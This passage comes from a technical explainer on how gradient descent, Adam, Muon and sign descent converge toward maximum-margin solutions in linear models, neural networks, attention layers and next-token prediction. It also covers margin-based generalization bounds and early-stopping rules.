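Muon applies the same operation to a running average of gradients. Computing singular values exactly is expensive for large matrices, so Muon approximates the operation in two stages. It first divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁷. It then applies a polynomial five times, which changes each singular value s to

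3.4445s - 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

These repeated applications are called Newton–Schulz iterations, and they push most singular values into a band around 1.

*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proved that the approximation changes the limit. With a positive ε, a fixed number of approximation iterations and small enough constant steps, Muon converges to the Frobenius maximum-margin direction, as gradient descent does. The proof covers the logistic and exponential losses, and also covers momentum for the logistic loss.

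The cause is similar to the one in Adam. Once the gradient is much smaller than ε, the first stage no longer scales it up to a standard size, so the polynomial is applied to singular values close to zero. For such small values the cubic and fifth-power terms are negligible, and each iteration multiplies every singular value by about 3.4445. Five iterations multiply them all by about 485 and leave their ratios unchanged. The update is then a gradient descent step plus an error of order ‖g‖². These errors have a finite sum, so Muon's weights stay within a bounded distance of a gradient descent path.

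Setting ε to zero does not make Muon maximize the spectral margin. Wu and colleagues show this with a matrix version of the one-point example, in which the signed example has 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Frobenius solution has diagonal entries in the ratio 2 to 1, and the spectral solution has equal entries. With ε = 0 and five iterations of Muon's polynomial, the first entry stays at about 0.62 times the second throughout training. The weaker direction of the example therefore gets the larger weight, which happens in neither solution. More iterations don't remove the problem, because the polynomial never settles singular values at exactly 1.

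A different polynomial, 1.5s - 0.5s³, does bring every singular value between 0 and 1 to 1 in the limit. Wu and colleagues use it to recover the spectral margin for the exponential loss. Their result allows a fixed positive ε but requires the number of iterations to grow with the logarithm of the training time. Their schedule uses 35 iterations at step 1,000 and 69 at step 1,000,000, while Muon usually uses five. For Muon's own polynomial, their guarantee requires ε to vary with the gradient and with a random number at each step, and it remains open whether a fixed ε can work.

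The theorem about practical Muon describes the limit but does not bound the time needed to approach it. In the experiments on the diagonal example, Muon turned towards the Frobenius direction earlier when ε was larger. This fits Fan and Szepesvári's account of Adam and suggests that a run with a small ε may end long before the turn is complete.

### What minibatches change

Random minibatches can change the limit of methods that normalize their steps, though they don't change the limit of ordinary gradient descent. An example with a large margin has a tiny gradient, so ordinary stochastic gradient descent barely moves when it draws one, but sign descent takes a full-sized step whatever the gradient's size. This cancels the exponential weighting that normally leaves only the support vectors with any influence.

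*The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) gives a two-point example in which sign descent fails when it uses one example at a time. In one version, the examples multiplied by their labels are (1, -0.5) and (-0.5, 1). Full-batch sign descent from zero moves along (1, 1) and classifies both points correctly. With one example at a time, each step is a multiple of (1, -1) or (-1, 1), so the weights stay on the line through zero and (1, -1). On that line, one example has a negative margin whenever the other has a positive one, so sign descent can't classify both correctly with any step size or random order.

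Momentum repairs this by averaging over several minibatches before taking the sign. Suppose each pass through the data uses k minibatches, the momentum fraction is β, and the sum norm of every input is at most R. Li and colleagues guarantee a margin that approaches at least

γ - 2(1 - β)k(k² - 1)R,

where γ is the full-batch maximum in the chosen norm. The guarantee is weak at common settings. With ten minibatches, R = 1 and γ = 0.1, it is positive only if β exceeds about 0.99995. In practice much less momentum can be enough. On a synthetic problem with 200 examples in minibatches of 20, normalized gradient descent converged to the Euclidean solution with β = 0.99 but not with β = 0.5.

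Li and colleagues also prove that variance reduction restores the exact full-batch margin for any batch size, though the convergence rate they guarantee is slower. Variance reduction corrects each minibatch gradient using a full gradient computed at the start of the pass.

With one example per step and no momentum, the limit can depend on different properties of the data. Li and colleagues analyse data in which each class has its own input axis and examples within a class differ only in scale. Sign descent and normalized gradient descent then converge to directions that depend on how many examples each class has, but not on their scale. The maximum-margin classifier instead depends on scale and not on class counts, since duplicating an example never changes it. Spectral descent behaves like normalized gradient descent here, because a single example's gradient has only one nonzero singular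 value.

Adam's limit also depends on the batching. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) studies Adam with one example per step. Here v averages the squares of single-example gradients rather than squaring the average gradient, so dividing by √v no longer reduces m to its sign. The paper constructs data sets on which this version converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier, although full-batch Adam without ε favours the max-norm. For general data, it analyses a simplified algorithm that approximates Adam when v has a very long memory, and finds that this algorithm maximizes the margin in a norm that depends on the data. The paper also proves that Signum, which takes the sign of a running average of gradients, reaches the max-norm margin at any batch size. Li and colleagues point out that this proof assumes the same minibatches in the same order on every pass,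 whereas most training reshuffles them.

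## Does the result hold for neural networks?

The linear theorem applies unchanged to the last layer of a neural network if the earlier layers are frozen. The last layer computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the vector of features that the earlier layers compute from the input x, so training only w amounts to training a linear classifier on φ(x). If some w satisfies y w·φ(x) > 0 for every training example, gradient descent on the logistic loss turns w towards the hard-margin solution for those features. Practitioners sometimes train this way, for instance when they retrain only the last layer of an existing network.

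When only the last layer is trained, the margin is a distance in feature space. An input can be far from the boundary by that measure and still need only a small change to cross it, if φ changes quickly nearby. When the earlier layers are trained too, the features change during training and the output is no longer linear in the weights, so the proofs for linear classifiers do not apply.

### Homogeneous networks

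Most of the theory for fully trained networks relies on a scaling property. Put all the weights of the network into one vector θ, and write f(θ; x) for its output. The network is homogeneous of order k if

f(cθ; x) = c^k f(θ; x) for every c > 0.

A linear classifier has order 1. The standard nonlinearity in these results is the ReLU function max(0, u), which satisfies max(0, cu) = c·max(0, u) for any c > 0, so each layer of weights contributes one factor of c. A fully connected or convolutional ReLU network without biases therefore has an order equal to its number of layers. Biases in the first layer preserve this scaling because they act as weights on a constant input, but biases in later layers break it. For example, in v·max(0, w·x) + b, doubling every parameter multiplies the first term by 4 and b by only 2.

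Rescaling a homogeneous network doesn't change its predicted labels, so they depend only on the direction of θ. The margin of an example is y f(θ; x), and the normalized margin is the smallest margin divided by ‖θ‖^k.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the linear result to these networks. For gradient flow, they assume that:

- The network is homogeneous and meets a technical regularity condition, which ReLU networks do.
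- The loss has an exponential tail, as the exponential, logistic and cross-entropy losses do.
- At some time, the summed loss falls below the loss of a single example with margin zero, which is 1 for the exponential loss and log 2 for the logistic loss.

The third condition replaces linear separability. It implies that the network already classifies every training example correctly, so the theorem describes only what happens after that point and doesn't show that training will reach it.

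From that time on, the loss goes to zero, ‖θ‖ goes to infinity, and a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. Every limit point of θ/‖θ‖ also lies along a vector that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions, of the problem

minimize ‖θ‖² subject to y f(θ; x) ≥ 1 for every example.

For a linear f, this is the hard-margin problem. For a nonlinear f, the KKT conditions differ only in that θ is a nonnegative combination of the gradients of the smallest margins rather than of the support vectors.

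The length ‖θ‖ grows like (log t)^(1/k), and the loss falls like 1/(t (log t)^(2-2/k)). With k = 1, these are the rates for linear classifiers. For gradient descent with finite steps, Lyu and Li also assume that the network is twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU.

In convolutional networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the normalized margin kept rising after the networks had fitted the data. With a constant step size, it was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. With steps that grew as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012. The margin also rose in networks with biases, which the theorem doesn't cover.

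### Why the margin keeps rising

The main step of the proof is short for the exponential loss L. Let ρ be the length of θ and qᵢ the margin of example i. Differentiating the scaling property with respect to c at c = 1 gives θ·∇qᵢ = k qᵢ. Now split the velocity of θ into an outward part with speed ρ′, which changes its length, and a sideways part with speed s, which changes its direction. Since the velocity is the sum of exp(-qᵢ)∇qᵢ over the examples,

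ρρ′ = k [exp(-q₁) q₁ + … + exp(-qₙ) qₙ] ≥ k L log(1/L).

The inequality holds because no margin is below log(1/L). The smoothed margin is μ = log(1/L)/ρ^k. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate ρ′² + s², so log μ changes at the rate

(ρ′² + s²)/(L log(1/L)) - kρ′/ρ.

By the first inequality, 1/(L log(1/L)) is at least k/(ρρ′). Substituting this cancels the outward terms, and what remains is

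rate of change of log μ ≥ k s²/(ρρ′).

So the smoothed margin never falls, and it rises whenever θ changes direction. It differs from the normalized margin by at most (log n)/ρ^k, which goes to zero.

The KKT conditions follow from the same inequality. Because the smoothed margin is bounded above, θ can turn only a limited amount relative to its growth, so there are arbitrarily late times when it moves almost straight outward. At those times θ is nearly parallel to the negative gradient, which is a sum of the vectors ∇qᵢ weighted by exp(-qᵢ). These weights concentrate on the examples with the smallest margins, so θ nearly satisfies the KKT conditions. Lyu and Li then show that every limit point of the direction of θ is the limit of a sequence of such near-solutions.

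The proof for linear classifiers also showed that the margin reaches its maximum, because moving along the maximum-margin direction always lowers the loss fast enough. A network may have no such direction, so the argument shows that its margin rises but not how far.

### Convergence in direction

A result about limit points doesn't guarantee that the direction converges. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction keeps moving around a circle. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for networks built from linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. Their proof uses a property called definability. Roughly, it holds for functions built in finitely many steps from polynomials, exponentials and maxima, and it prevents endless oscillation. Under this assumption and those of Lyu and Li, the path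 of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length, so the direction and each example's margin divided by ‖θ‖^k both converge.

If the gradients of the network's output are also continuous, the negative gradient of the loss converges to the same direction as θ. Ji and Telgarsky call this property alignment, and it is generally stronger than the KKT conditions. The continuity condition holds for the squared ReLU but not for the ReLU.

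They checked the prediction on CIFAR images with two convolutional networks. One was a version of AlexNet without biases, which is homogeneous of order 5. The other was an unmodified DenseNet, which the theorem does not cover because it has biases and skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past the layer). The normalized margins stabilized in both networks.

### Stationary points that are not maxima

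For a linear classifier, any vector that satisfies the KKT conditions maximizes the margin. For a network, the constraints are not convex, so satisfying the conditions is more like having a zero gradient, which also happens at saddle points. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) showed that gradient flow can converge to a direction that isn't even a local maximum of the margin.

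Their simplest example is a network with two inputs and four weights,

f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂,

and a single example x = (1, 2) with label +1. Training starts with a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = 0. The gradient for a₂ is proportional to b₂ and the gradient for b₂ is proportional to a₂, so both stay at zero. The limit, scaled to a margin of 1, is the starting point itself, with squared length 2. But for any small ε > 0, the weights a = b = (√(1-ε), √(ε/2)) also have a margin of 1, and their squared length is only 2 - ε. The best solution ignores the first input altogether and has squared length 1, so gradient flow reaches half of the largest normalized margin.

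Starting a₂ and b₂ slightly away from zero changes the limit, but the second input dominates only once the loss is extremely small. Suppose both start at 0.1. Under gradient flow on the exponential loss, a₂ then always equals 0.1a₁², so a₂b₂ eventually outgrows a₁b₁. The two products become equal only when the margin reaches 300, at a loss of about 10⁻¹³⁰.

A ReLU network can get stuck even if none of its weights start at exactly zero. Vardi and colleagues take the inputs (1, 1/4) and (-1, 1/4), both with label +1, and a network with two hidden neurons. If the first neuron is active on both inputs and has a positive output weight, while the second is active on neither, the second never receives a gradient. The first must then fit two nearly opposite inputs alone, which requires a weight vector with a squared length of 8 to reach a margin of 1. With one neuron for each input, a squared length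 of about 3.9 is enough.

For randomly oriented neurons, this unlucky start has a probability of about 0.6%. A wider network would be less likely to lack a useful neuron, but Vardi and colleagues also construct a four-neuron ReLU network that misses even a local maximum although none of its neurons has zero weights in the limit. They prove positive results too, some of which require a condition on the limiting network:

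| Network | Condition on the limit | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | None | Global maximum |
| Two-layer linear, no shared weights | No hidden neuron has all-zero input weights | Global maximum |
| Two-layer ReLU, no shared weights | Every hidden neuron has a nonzero input on every training example | Local maximum |
| Two-layer convolutional, linear or ReLU | The same | None |
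| Diagonal, three or more layers | The same | None |

In a diagonal network, such as the four-weight example, each input has its own chain of weights. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at several positions, so the results for unshared weights don't cover them.

### What a small parameter norm means for the function

Even where the margin reaches its maximum, the KKT problem minimizes the length of θ, but users care about the function that the network computes. The same function can require a longer θ in one architecture than in another. Linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity, are the clearest example. They all compute β·x for some vector β, so they differ only in how long θ must be to produce each β.

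In a fully connected linear network with k layers, the shortest parameters that produce β give every layer the length ‖β‖^(1/k). Their total squared length is k‖β‖^(2/k), so minimizing the length of the parameters also minimizes the length of β, and the solution is again the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier. Ji and Telgarsky prove that gradient flow reaches it at any depth if the initial summed loss is below the loss of one example with margin zero. They also show that each weight matrix, divided by its length, converges to a rank-one matrix.

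In a diagonal network with k layers, each entry βⱼ of β is a product of k separate weights. For a given βⱼ, the sum of the squares of these weights is smallest when they are equal in size, and that minimum is k|βⱼ|^(2/k). With two layers, minimizing the length of θ therefore minimizes the sum norm of β. With more layers, the preference for a few large entries is even stronger.

A linear convolutional network whose filters are as wide as the input behaves like a diagonal network in different coordinates. A signal is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and its Fourier coefficients record each wave's size and phase. Convolution multiplies each coefficient of the input by the filter's coefficient at the same frequency, just as a diagonal layer multiplies each input by its own weight. Minimizing the length of θ therefore favours a β made of few frequencies. Gunasekar and coauthors derived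 these correspondences in a second paper from 2018.

The single signed example (3, 1) from the comparison of optimizers separates the three architectures:

| Two-layer linear network | Norm that it minimizes | Direction of β |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Euclidean norm of β | (3, 1) |
| Diagonal | Sum norm of β | (1, 0) |
| Convolutional | Sum norm of the Fourier coefficients of β | (1, 1) |

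With two inputs there are only two frequencies, the constant (1, 1) and the alternation (1, -1), and the example has a larger component along the constant. The three directions are the ones that gradient descent, coordinate descent and sign descent select for a single-layer classifier, so changing the architecture can have the same effect as changing the optimizer. The optimizer also matters within a given network. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) relates Adam and Muon to KKT conditions for margins in other norms.

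These correspondences are guaranteed only if training finds the true minimum of the parameter problem. Vardi and colleagues point out that the correspondences can fail at other KKT points, and the diagonal network stuck on its first input is an example. Their guarantee for two-layer linear networks also helps little here. It requires every hidden neuron to keep nonzero weights in the limit, but minimizing the sum norm in a diagonal network with more inputs than examples usually sets some neurons' weights to zero.

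The size of the starting weights also affects the classifier if training stops at a finite loss. Vardi describes a result for certain diagonal networks showing that when the starting weights are large relative to the target loss, the classifier is determined by the Euclidean norm rather than the sum norm, which favors sparse solutions. A small case can be solved exactly. Suppose βⱼ = uⱼ² - vⱼ², every u and v starts at α, and training on the signed example (1, 2) stops when the exponential loss reaches 10⁻¹⁰. With α = 10, β points almost exactly along (1, 2), the Euclidean solution. With α = 0.01, it points along (1, 340), close to the sum-norm solution (0, 1). Both runs would converge in direction to (0, 1) if training continued forever.

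For wide two-layer networks with a nonlinearity, a sum norm appears again, this time over neurons. If the network's output is a sum of terms ±max(0, w·x)², each term equals ‖w‖² times the output of a neuron with the same sign and direction but a weight vector of length 1. The squared length of θ is the sum of these ‖w‖² factors. The smallest such sum that can produce a given function is called the function's variation norm.

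Chizat and Bach proved in 2020 that gradient flow on infinitely wide networks of this kind maximizes the margin in the variation norm. Ji and Telgarsky note that the proof assumes the weights and gradients converge in direction. Infinite width removes the problem in the two-neuron example, because neurons of both signs cover every direction from the start. Some maximum-margin solution needs no more neurons than there are training examples, by the same argument used to show that sum-norm classifiers are sparse.

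Ji and Telgarsky give a version for finite width. Suppose that inputs have length at most 1 and that, at some point in training, every direction has neurons of both signs within ε of it. If each neuron is also within ε of its final direction at that point, the limiting margin is at most 4ε below the infinite-width maximum. The number of neurons needed to cover all directions grows exponentially with the input dimension, so this guarantee is realistic only for low-dimensional inputs.

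### Biases, skip connections and other departures from homogeneity

Most networks in use have biases or skip connections, so they aren't homogeneous. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to networks that are nearly homogeneous. Its condition, near-homogeneity of order k, allows the output to depart from exact scaling by terms that grow more slowly than ‖θ‖^k. The two-layer network v·max(0, w·x) + b meets this condition with k = 2, because the bias grows only like ‖θ‖. The condition also covers residual networks (ResNets) without batch normalization, DenseNets, and networks that replace ReLU with smooth alternatives such as GELU.

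For the exponential loss, Cai and colleagues prove that the normalized margin rises almost monotonically and that the direction of θ converges. If the gradient is also continuous and nearly homogeneous, the limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions of a margin problem. These results hold for gradient flow. They also hold for gradient descent with any fixed step size η, provided the network is twice differentiable and the loss has already fallen below a level of order 1/η.

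They also need a stronger form of separability. The loss must become so small that every margin exceeds a bound on the lower-order terms. The leading part of the network, which scales exactly like ‖θ‖^k, then classifies every example correctly on its own.

The margin problem concerns only that leading part, which in a residual network is the path through every layer. The limit is therefore a KKT point of the margin problem for the network with its skip connections removed. The lower-order terms shrink relative to the leading part as ‖θ‖ grows, but ‖θ‖ grows only like (log t)^(1/k). For ResNet-50, a common image model with k = 50, doubling ‖θ‖ at that rate would require log t to increase by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

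The theorem does not cover normalization layers or softmax attention, a standard component of language models. Their outputs stay bounded however large the weights become, so they have no positive order of growth.

Two papers from 2026 extend the theory in other directions. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* studies mirror flow, a version of gradient flow that measures distance differently, and finds KKT points of a correspondingly different problem. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* analyzes a very small network trained on data that no linear classifier can separate, with step sizes up to and beyond the edge of stability. The limit can be written exactly and satisfies the KKT conditions.

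### Attention

In an attention layer, the exponential tail comes from inside the network as well as from the loss. The layer takes a sequence of token vectors x and a query vector z, and gives each token the score x·Wz, where W is a trainable matrix. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are proportional to the exponentials of the scores and add up to 1. The output is the average of the tokens, weighted by these attention weights.

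*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) first connected this layer to the hard-margin problem. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, extended the connection to self-attention, the form used in transformers. In their main setting, a fixed linear function turns the layer's output into a prediction, and only the attention weights train. One token in each sequence then usually contributes more to the correct prediction than any other, and the loss is lowest when that token gets all the attention. With two tokens, a score gap of g leaves the wrong one an attention weight of 1/(1 + exp(g)). This never reaches zero, so W has to grow without bound, and its direction should tend to the solution of

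minimize ‖W‖ subject to (x* - x)·Wz ≥ 1,

where x* is the best token in a sequence, x is any other token in it, and ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm. The margin here separates tokens within one input, whereas the usual margin separates inputs of different classes.

For almost all data sets, the problem has a solution when the tokens have at least as many dimensions as there are training sequences, and at least T - 1 dimensions for sequences of T tokens. But gradient descent may not select the best tokens. From a suitable starting point, it converges to a maximum-margin direction for a locally optimal choice of tokens, in which each selected token only has to score higher than its neighbours. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove convergence to the global solution under further geometric conditions, and in their experiments such convergence became more common as the dimension increased.

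In a transformer, W is usually the product KQᵀ of two trained matrices. Among the pairs K and Q that produce a given W, the smallest possible sum of squared entries is twice the nuclear norm of W, which is the sum of its singular values. This is the matrix counterpart of the two-layer diagonal network, and it favours a low-rank W. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove the result for minimizers under a vanishing penalty, and gradient descent behaved the same way in their experiments.

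With a nonlinear function after the attention layer, the best output may blend several tokens. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) notes that most work in this line trains only the weights of a single attention layer, and studies the case where the token vectors are also trained.

### Next-token prediction

Language models learn to predict the next token from the tokens before it, called the context, by minimizing cross-entropy. Unlike in ordinary classification, the same context can occur many times with different next tokens. The loss then can't approach zero, because its lower bound is the entropy of the next token given its context in the training data.

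*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyses next-token prediction with a trainable last layer on fixed context features. Suppose "doctor" follows a certain context three times, "lawyer" follows it once, and "run" never does. To reach the lower bound on the training loss, "doctor" must score log 3 higher than "lawyer", and both must score infinitely higher than "run".

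The weights split into two components. One converges to a finite matrix that reproduces the log-odds of the tokens seen after each context. The other, perpendicular to the first, grows without bound, and its direction maximizes the margin between the tokens that occur after a context and those that don't. Ji and Telgarsky's result for partly separable data has the same form.

Thrampoulidis assumes that the log-odds equations have a solution and that some weight matrix separates seen from unseen tokens while giving all the seen tokens of a context equal scores. Both conditions hold if the feature vectors of the distinct contexts are linearly independent, because the last layer can then give each context any set of scores. Linear independence requires at least as many features as distinct contexts, but large language models train on far more distinct contexts than they have features.

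## Does maximizing the margin reduce errors on new data?

Every separator classifies the training set perfectly, but separators differ on new inputs. The error rate, the fraction of new examples a classifier gets wrong, depends only on the direction of w. The average logistic loss on new examples also depends on the length of w, because a longer w makes every prediction more confident. Under gradient descent, the direction converges while the length keeps growing, so one of these measures can rise while the other falls. In the results below, new examples come from the same distribution as the training data.

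### A bound that depends only on the margin

The classical argument for large margins is a bound on the error rate. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, recall the first version, which Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved in 1999. Take n independent training examples from any distribution over inputs of length at most 1. With probability at least 1 - δ, every classifier whose normalized margin on these examples is at least γ has an error rate of at most

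c [(log n)²/(γ²n) + log(e/δ)/n],

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the data. The second term pays for the confidence level and is usually small. The first term is small only if n is well above 1/γ². The number of features doesn't appear. If inputs can have length up to R, γ/R takes the place of γ.

Larsen and Schalburg reduce (log n)² to log(eγ²n). Grønlund and coauthors had already constructed distributions on which some classifier with margin γ has an error rate of this order, so the bound can now be improved only by a constant factor.

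The proof works because a large margin lets us round w without changing most of the labels it predicts. We project the data at random into k dimensions and round the projected w to a grid point. If k is of order log(γ²n)/γ², few margins change by more than γ/2, so most predicted labels stay the same. The grid has N points, where log N is proportional to k. A single classifier with error rate ε labels all n independent examples correctly with probability at most exp(-εn). The probability that any of N such classifiers does so is at most N exp(-εn), which is small once ε slightly exceeds (log N)/n. This ratio is of order log(γ²n)/(γ²n).

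Without the constant and the δ term, the improved bound for γ = 0.1 is 5.6% with 10,000 examples and 33% with 1,000. With 100 examples it is 100%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

More data doesn't always improve the bound, because the margin can shrink as n grows. When there are many more independent features than examples, the signed examples are nearly perpendicular to each other. For n perpendicular examples of length R, the point of their convex hull closest to the origin is their average, which has length R/√n. So γ/R is 1/√n, γ²n/R² is 1, and the bound is trivial for every n. The margin also doesn't depend on the labels. If the labels are coin flips, no classifier can do better than a 50% error rate on new data, yet a bound based only on γ, R and n has the same value as it would for meaningful labels.

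In *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020) ran simulations with 32 training examples and a growing number of features. The margin bound they used, which had explicit constants, was always above 1. As the number of features grew, the normalized margin rose in both of their designs, but the error rate rose in one and fell in the other.

### Validation loss can rise while errors fall

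Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data:

| Epoch | Length of last-layer weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
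| 2,000 | 25.9 | 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 1.01 | 8.9% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9% while the validation loss more than doubled. Most of the drop in error came before epoch 400, while the network was still correcting training errors. After that, the error fell by only about 0.2 percentage points, or 20 images in 10,000, so this run is weak evidence that margin growth after a perfect fit reduces errors.

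For a linear classifier, the validation loss rises because the loss keeps growing on examples that the maximum-margin classifier gets wrong. Let z be a signed validation example of this kind, with ŵ·z = -m. For almost all data sets, w(t) is ŵ log t plus a bounded residual, so the margin of z is -m log t plus a bounded term. The logistic loss at a margin of -u is at least u, so the loss on z grows like m log t. An example with ŵ·z = +m has a loss of about t^(-m), which goes to zero.

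A single misclassified example is enough to make the total validation loss rise. Suppose a validation set has 999 examples with ŵ·z = 1 and one with ŵ·z = -1, and ignore the residual. At t = 1,000 the summed loss is about 7.9, of which 6.9 comes from the misclassified example. At t = 1,000,000 the sum is 13.8, nearly all of it from that example, although the predicted labels are the same at both times.

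The CIFAR-10 figures fit this account. If misclassified images produce nearly all of the validation loss, the average loss per error rose from about 4.2 at epoch 50 to 13.3 at epoch 4,000. A loss of 13.3 means the network gives the correct class a probability of about two in a million.

### Stopping rules and confidence estimates

A common rule is to stop training when the validation loss starts to rise. In the CIFAR-10 run, training would have stopped near epoch 50 under this rule, when the error rate was still 3.5 points above its final value. Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the validation error instead.

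That advice suits users who need only labels. Users who also need probabilities have to correct the length of w. Suppose the two classes are equally common and their inputs, projected onto w/‖w‖, follow Gaussians with means +1 and -1 and variance 1. The error rate is 16% at any length, but the predicted probabilities are correct only at length 2, where the expected logistic loss is 0.36. At length 20 the loss is about 1.7, and an input at the mean of its own class gets a probability of 0.999999998 instead of the correct 0.88.

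*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a stopping rule. It splits the expected loss into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is how much the loss would fall if each predicted probability were replaced by the true label frequency among inputs that receive that prediction. Refinement error is the remaining loss, which reflects how well the model tells the classes apart. The two errors usually reach their minima at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest validation loss is a compromise between the two.

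Berta and colleagues' remedy uses temperature scaling, which multiplies all scores by one positive number chosen to minimize the loss on held-out data. For a linear classifier, this changes the length of w but not its direction. They apply it after every epoch, select the epoch with the lowest rescaled validation loss, and keep the rescaling in the final model. They tested the rule with two image networks on three data sets, with ten runs for each combination. It gave a lower test loss than stopping on the ordinary validation loss and rescaling afterwards, and did so more consistently than stopping on validation accuracy. On small tabular data sets, the results were noisier and less clear.

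### Guarantees that don't need the limit

The direction of w can take an astronomical number of steps to settle, so a guarantee for the limit says little about a real run. Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, bounds the error rate at every time T. The theorem assumes a separable distribution, in which one classifier gives every possible example a normalized margin of at least γ. If inputs have length at most 1 and training starts at zero, the error rate is at most of order

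1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²n),

up to logarithmic factors. This holds for gradient flow, gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent. The second term is nearly the best that any learning algorithm can guarantee in this setting.

The proof shows that most training examples get a good margin early. Let ε be the average exponential loss at time T. The vector of length log(1/ε)/γ in the maximum-margin direction has a loss of at most ε. On a convex loss, gradient flow never moves away from a point whose loss is no higher than its own, so w can be at most twice as long as that vector. At most a fraction p of the examples can have a loss above ε/p, and all the others have margins of at least log(p/ε). Dividing by the length of w shows that their normalized margins are at least

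(γ/2) · log(p/ε)/log(1/ε).

For example, when the average loss is 10⁻⁴, at least 99% of the examples have a normalized margin of γ/4 or more. For γ = 0.1, gradient flow reaches this loss by time 1,000,000, no matter how much longer its direction takes to converge. A version of the margin bound that allows a few small margins then limits the error on new data.

This result doesn't require gradient descent to reach the maximum margin. Once T is about n, the guarantee doesn't improve with further training, apart from logarithmic factors, so it gives no reason to keep training toward the maximum margin.

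Schliserman and Koren (2022), in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, prove a similar bound for the logistic loss on new examples, again for separable distributions:

(log T)²/(γ²T) + (log T)²/(γ²n), up to a constant.

They measure how much w depends on any single training example. With an exponential tail and inputs of length at most 1, the length of an example's gradient is at most its loss, so no example has much influence once the training loss is small. The second term grows with T, as it must given the derivation for misclassified examples, but it stays small until log T is comparable to γ√n. With γ = 0.1 and a million examples, that happens when T is about e¹⁰⁰. The validation loss on CIFAR-10 rose much sooner, in a network that still misclassified about 10% of validation images.

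For losses with power-law tails, stopping early improves the guarantee on the error rate. With a loss that falls like 1/u, Schliserman and Koren obtain an error bound of order n^(-1/3) after n steps. In the limit of infinitely many steps, the margin guaranteed for gradient descent is too small for the standard margin bound to be useful. These are both upper bounds on the error, so the actual error rates may differ less.

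### When every example is a support vector

When a model has far more features than training examples, as many do, the maximum-margin classifier can coincide with the least-squares solution. This happens when every example is a support vector with positive dual weight. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) shows that, for linearly independent inputs, every example is such a support vector if and only if each one would get a margin below 1 from the minimum-norm least-squares solution fitted to all the others. An example that would already get a margin above 1 from that solution needs no dual weight.

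A rough calculation shows how many features this takes. With d standard Gaussian features and labels independent of them, the least-squares solution for the other examples has a squared length of about n/d. The margin it gives to the left-out example is Gaussian with variance n/d, and exceeds 1 with a probability of roughly exp(-d/(2n)). For it to be unlikely that any of the n examples has a margin above 1, d must be above about 2n log n, which is about 14,000 features for 1,000 examples. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, prove that the transition is sharp for Gaussian features, and that d must grow faster than n for a broader class of independent features. Nearly all examples become support vectors well before that. According to a formula that Hsu and colleagues cite from Buhot and Gordon, the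 fraction is about 99.8% with ten features per example.

If every example is a support vector, all the constraints hold with equality, so w·x = y throughout the training set. The maximum-margin classifier is then the minimum-norm least-squares solution, and gradient descent from zero converges to the same direction with the logistic loss as with the squared loss. No example has a larger margin than the others, so the exponential tail of the logistic loss does not make any example's influence negligible.

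In this regime the classifier can have a low error rate even though the margin bound is trivial. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, study inputs of the form x = yμ + noise, where μ is a fixed vector and the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, d is at least of order n², and μ is neither too short nor too long, the error rate is at most

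exp(-C n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + d)) for some constant C.

The fraction in the exponent is the squared ratio of the mean to the standard deviation of a new signed example's score. With nearly perpendicular examples, the dual weights are nearly equal, so w points roughly along the average of the signed examples. That average is μ plus noise with a squared length of d/n. Using it to score a new signed example gives a mean of about ‖μ‖² and a standard deviation of √(‖μ‖² + d/n).

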